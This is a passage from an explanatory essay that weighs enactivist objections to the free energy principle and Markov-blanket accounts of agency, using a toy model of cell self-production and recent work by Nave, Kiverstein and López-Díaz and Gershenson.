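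Death is a harder case. Suppose each animal in a large group has a one in 1,000 chance of dying on any given day. About 37 per cent are alive after 1,000 days, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000 days. The only distribution that stops changing is the one in which all are dead, so if the model includes death, death is the least surprising state. A modeller can avoid this by counting only the living animals. The distribution of states among the survivors may settle down even while their number falls, and mathematicians call such a distribution quasi-stationary. If deaths are rare compared with the process under study, such as a heartbeat, the usual derivation may still be a good approximation. But this requires later survivors to resemble earlier ones, which isn't true of animals that grow and age.

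One could treat a butterfly's whole life cycle as a single steady state with many stages. But an individual butterfly never becomes a caterpillar again. Only the lineage returns to that stage, in every generation, so the steady state would belong to the lineage rather than to the individual we wanted to describe as an agent.

Enactivists also say that organisms change which variables matter to them. A bacterium that picks up a new gene may become able to digest a sugar it previously ignored. A modeller who knew this in advance could have included the sugar and the enzyme from the start, with the enzyme at zero, but nobody can list everything an organism might one day respond to. The positions and velocities of all the atoms are a complete list, as a physicist may point out, but at that level the cell has no fixed boundary, because it keeps exchanging atoms with its surroundings. At the level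 where the boundary is fairly stable, the list of relevant variables may have to grow.

Some influences also reach the inside of an organism without first changing its surface. X-rays pass through the skin and can damage DNA directly. If the skin is the blanket, this breaks the rule that external states can't act directly on internal ones, yet nobody thinks that patients stop being agents during an X-ray. A defender can repair the model by counting the radiation that passes through the skin as part of the blanket. This is legitimate, but it reverses the order of explanation, because we adjust the blanket to fit our existing judgment that the patient is an agent.

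### Making a boundary and having one

Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) develops the objection at length. It disputes the idea that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. The book places the free energy principle in the tradition of cybernetics, which used feedback to explain how both guided missiles and animals stay on course when disturbed. According to the New Books Network's summary, Nave's thesis is that this framework is inadequate for living organisms because they are inherently unstable and have to produce themselves through metabolism.

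Her earlier commentary explains why this matters for blankets. When Huygens's clocks wind down, the beam between them remains and will connect them again if someone restarts them. An organism that stops altogether loses the structures that kept it going, because its own chemistry has to keep rebuilding them. Nave says a statistical network with a blanket describes how a system's structure constrains its activity, but not how the structure depends on that activity.

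A very simple model of a cell, again with invented numbers, shows how far this is right. Let m be the amount of membrane and e the amount of enzyme:

```
membrane   dm/dt = e − m
enzyme     de/dt = 2.5 m² / (1 + m²) − e
```

The enzyme builds the membrane, and the membrane holds in the ingredients for making the enzyme. Each decays if the other is missing. The model has two stable states: a living cell, where the amounts of enzyme and membrane are both 2, and a dead one, where both are 0. The tipping point between them is at 0.5, so a damaged cell with both amounts at 0.6 recovers, and one with both at 0.4 dies.

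If we add a little noise, the system hovers near whichever resting state it is in, and for as long as it stays there we can work out which nearby states are usual and which are surprising. The dead state is steadier than the living one. Small disturbances fade at a rate of 1 in the dead state, whereas the slowest ones in the living state fade at a rate of only 0.37. Persistence in a limited set of states therefore doesn't distinguish the living cell from the dead one. The living cell differs because each part replaces the other as it decays. The variable m also remains in the equations after the membrane has gone, so a model can include a variable for a boundary that no longer exists.

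However, the model takes only two ordinary equations, and someone could add an outside world to it and look for a Markov blanket. This kind of mathematics can therefore represent self-production. Nave's objection is strong against anyone who defines a living system by its blanket and steady state, but weaker against someone who explicitly includes self-production in the model and uses free energy to analyse the result.

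### What the defenders offer

Kiverstein and colleagues take roughly this second position. They accept that pendulums and Watt governors fit the free energy principle, and that inference is only a description of what such systems do. They think enactivism explains what makes things matter to an organism, and that the principle can be used to model this formally. They see the principle's generality as an advantage, since a framework that covers very different systems may also cover agents.

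Their main example is chemotaxis, in which a bacterium moves towards chemicals it can use and away from harmful ones. Tschantz and colleagues simulated an agent that learned to do this by minimising expected free energy, the score for possible actions described earlier. Kiverstein and colleagues present the simulation as adaptive active inference, because the agent changes its own relation to its surroundings. The simulation is good evidence that the framework can model adaptive movement. But it doesn't show that free energy minimisation accounts for self-production, because the simulated bacterium doesn't have to build the computer it runs on.

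Kiverstein and colleagues answer the objection about history with the idea of metastability. In a metastable system, patterns of large-scale coordination keep forming and breaking up. On average the system revisits the same attracting states, but it never settles in any of them, and its route depends on its past. They suggest that agents are metastable and that adaptive active inference could model them, though as far as they know nobody has yet built the formal models. The proposal would answer the claim that steady-state systems can't learn from experience, but it is less clear that it deals with novelty. The person with two habits also returns to familiar patterns, and can do so for years without acquiring a new one.

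*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a defence of the principle, points instead to the path version of the theory, which doesn't need a steady state. A path doesn't have to return to where it began, so it can include death or metamorphosis. But a modeller still has to say which variables are internal, external, sensory and active. If an organism acquires new ways of sensing or acting, the modeller has to revise those groups, and the theory doesn't specify when or how.

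Kiverstein and colleagues are especially interested in robots, which have no metabolism. They follow a proposal that a robot could become an agent by acquiring patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves, as some habits do. Such patterns create a further problem for blankets. The habit of riding a bicycle involves legs, pedals and a road, and it breaks down if any is missing. If the self-sustaining pattern is what makes something an agent, then the agent's organisation includes objects that a blanket around its body would leave outside. One could draw the blanket around the bicycle too, but most of us would still say that the rider is the one who acts.

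### Starting from self-production

In *A Matter of Time* (June 2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that having a Markov blanket doesn't make a system an agent. They treat Markov blankets and active inference as "derived modeling tools". They point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions, and argue that such a description can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries, or which ones produce the constraints that give the description its biological meaning.

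They start from a model of the cell by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, which represents two kinds of process, fabrication and assembly. Roughly, a cell makes its components and then puts them together into the machinery that makes more components. López-Díaz and Gershenson add time to this picture. The structures that direct a cell's chemistry act for a while, decay, and need rebuilding, each at its own pace. By removing particular relations from the full model, they obtain simpler kinds of organisation, which they use to separate four notions that other writers often run together:

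| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while exchanging matter with its surroundings |
| Goal-directedness | It tends to maintain the conditions that keep it viable |
| Agency | It adjusts its own interaction with its environment in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | It can rebuild the variables, ways of sensing and acting, and norms that define its future viability |

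They don't present these as rungs on an evolutionary ladder, and they allow for exceptions.

A candle flame seems to fall short at the start. It partly sustains itself, because its heat melts the wax and draws vapour from the wick, but it makes neither wax nor wick and can't replace them when they run out. A cell, by contrast, makes its own enzymes and membrane. The 2013 remark about flames didn't capture this difference, which doesn't depend on how fast molecules come and go.

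López-Díaz and Gershenson also keep probabilistic models, redescribing an organism as a Bayesian network whose probabilities change with its context, material and past interactions. A researcher could still look for a Markov blanket in such a network, but a blanket found at one stage of the organism's life might not hold at the next. This description accommodates much of what enactivists say about history.

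The proposal is still mainly theoretical. Its measurable signs of agency are provisional, and anticipation is hard to establish. Suppose a bacterium that meets one sugar starts making an enzyme for a second sugar, which usually arrives an hour later. This could be anticipation, or it could be a fixed response that natural selection favoured because the sugars usually came in that order. Researchers could reverse the order and see whether the bacterium, or only its distant descendants, changed its response. They would then have to decide whether an inherited response counts as the bacterium's own anticipation, which is partly a question about what "agency" should mean.

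None of these tests requires a Markov blanket. Researchers do need to know which processes belong to the bacterium, but they can find out by seeing which ones keep one another going. If they then calculated how completely the membrane separates inside from outside, they might find that some dependence between the two remains. The bacterium would still be rebuilding itself and preparing for the second sugar, so this would be no reason to stop calling it an agent.
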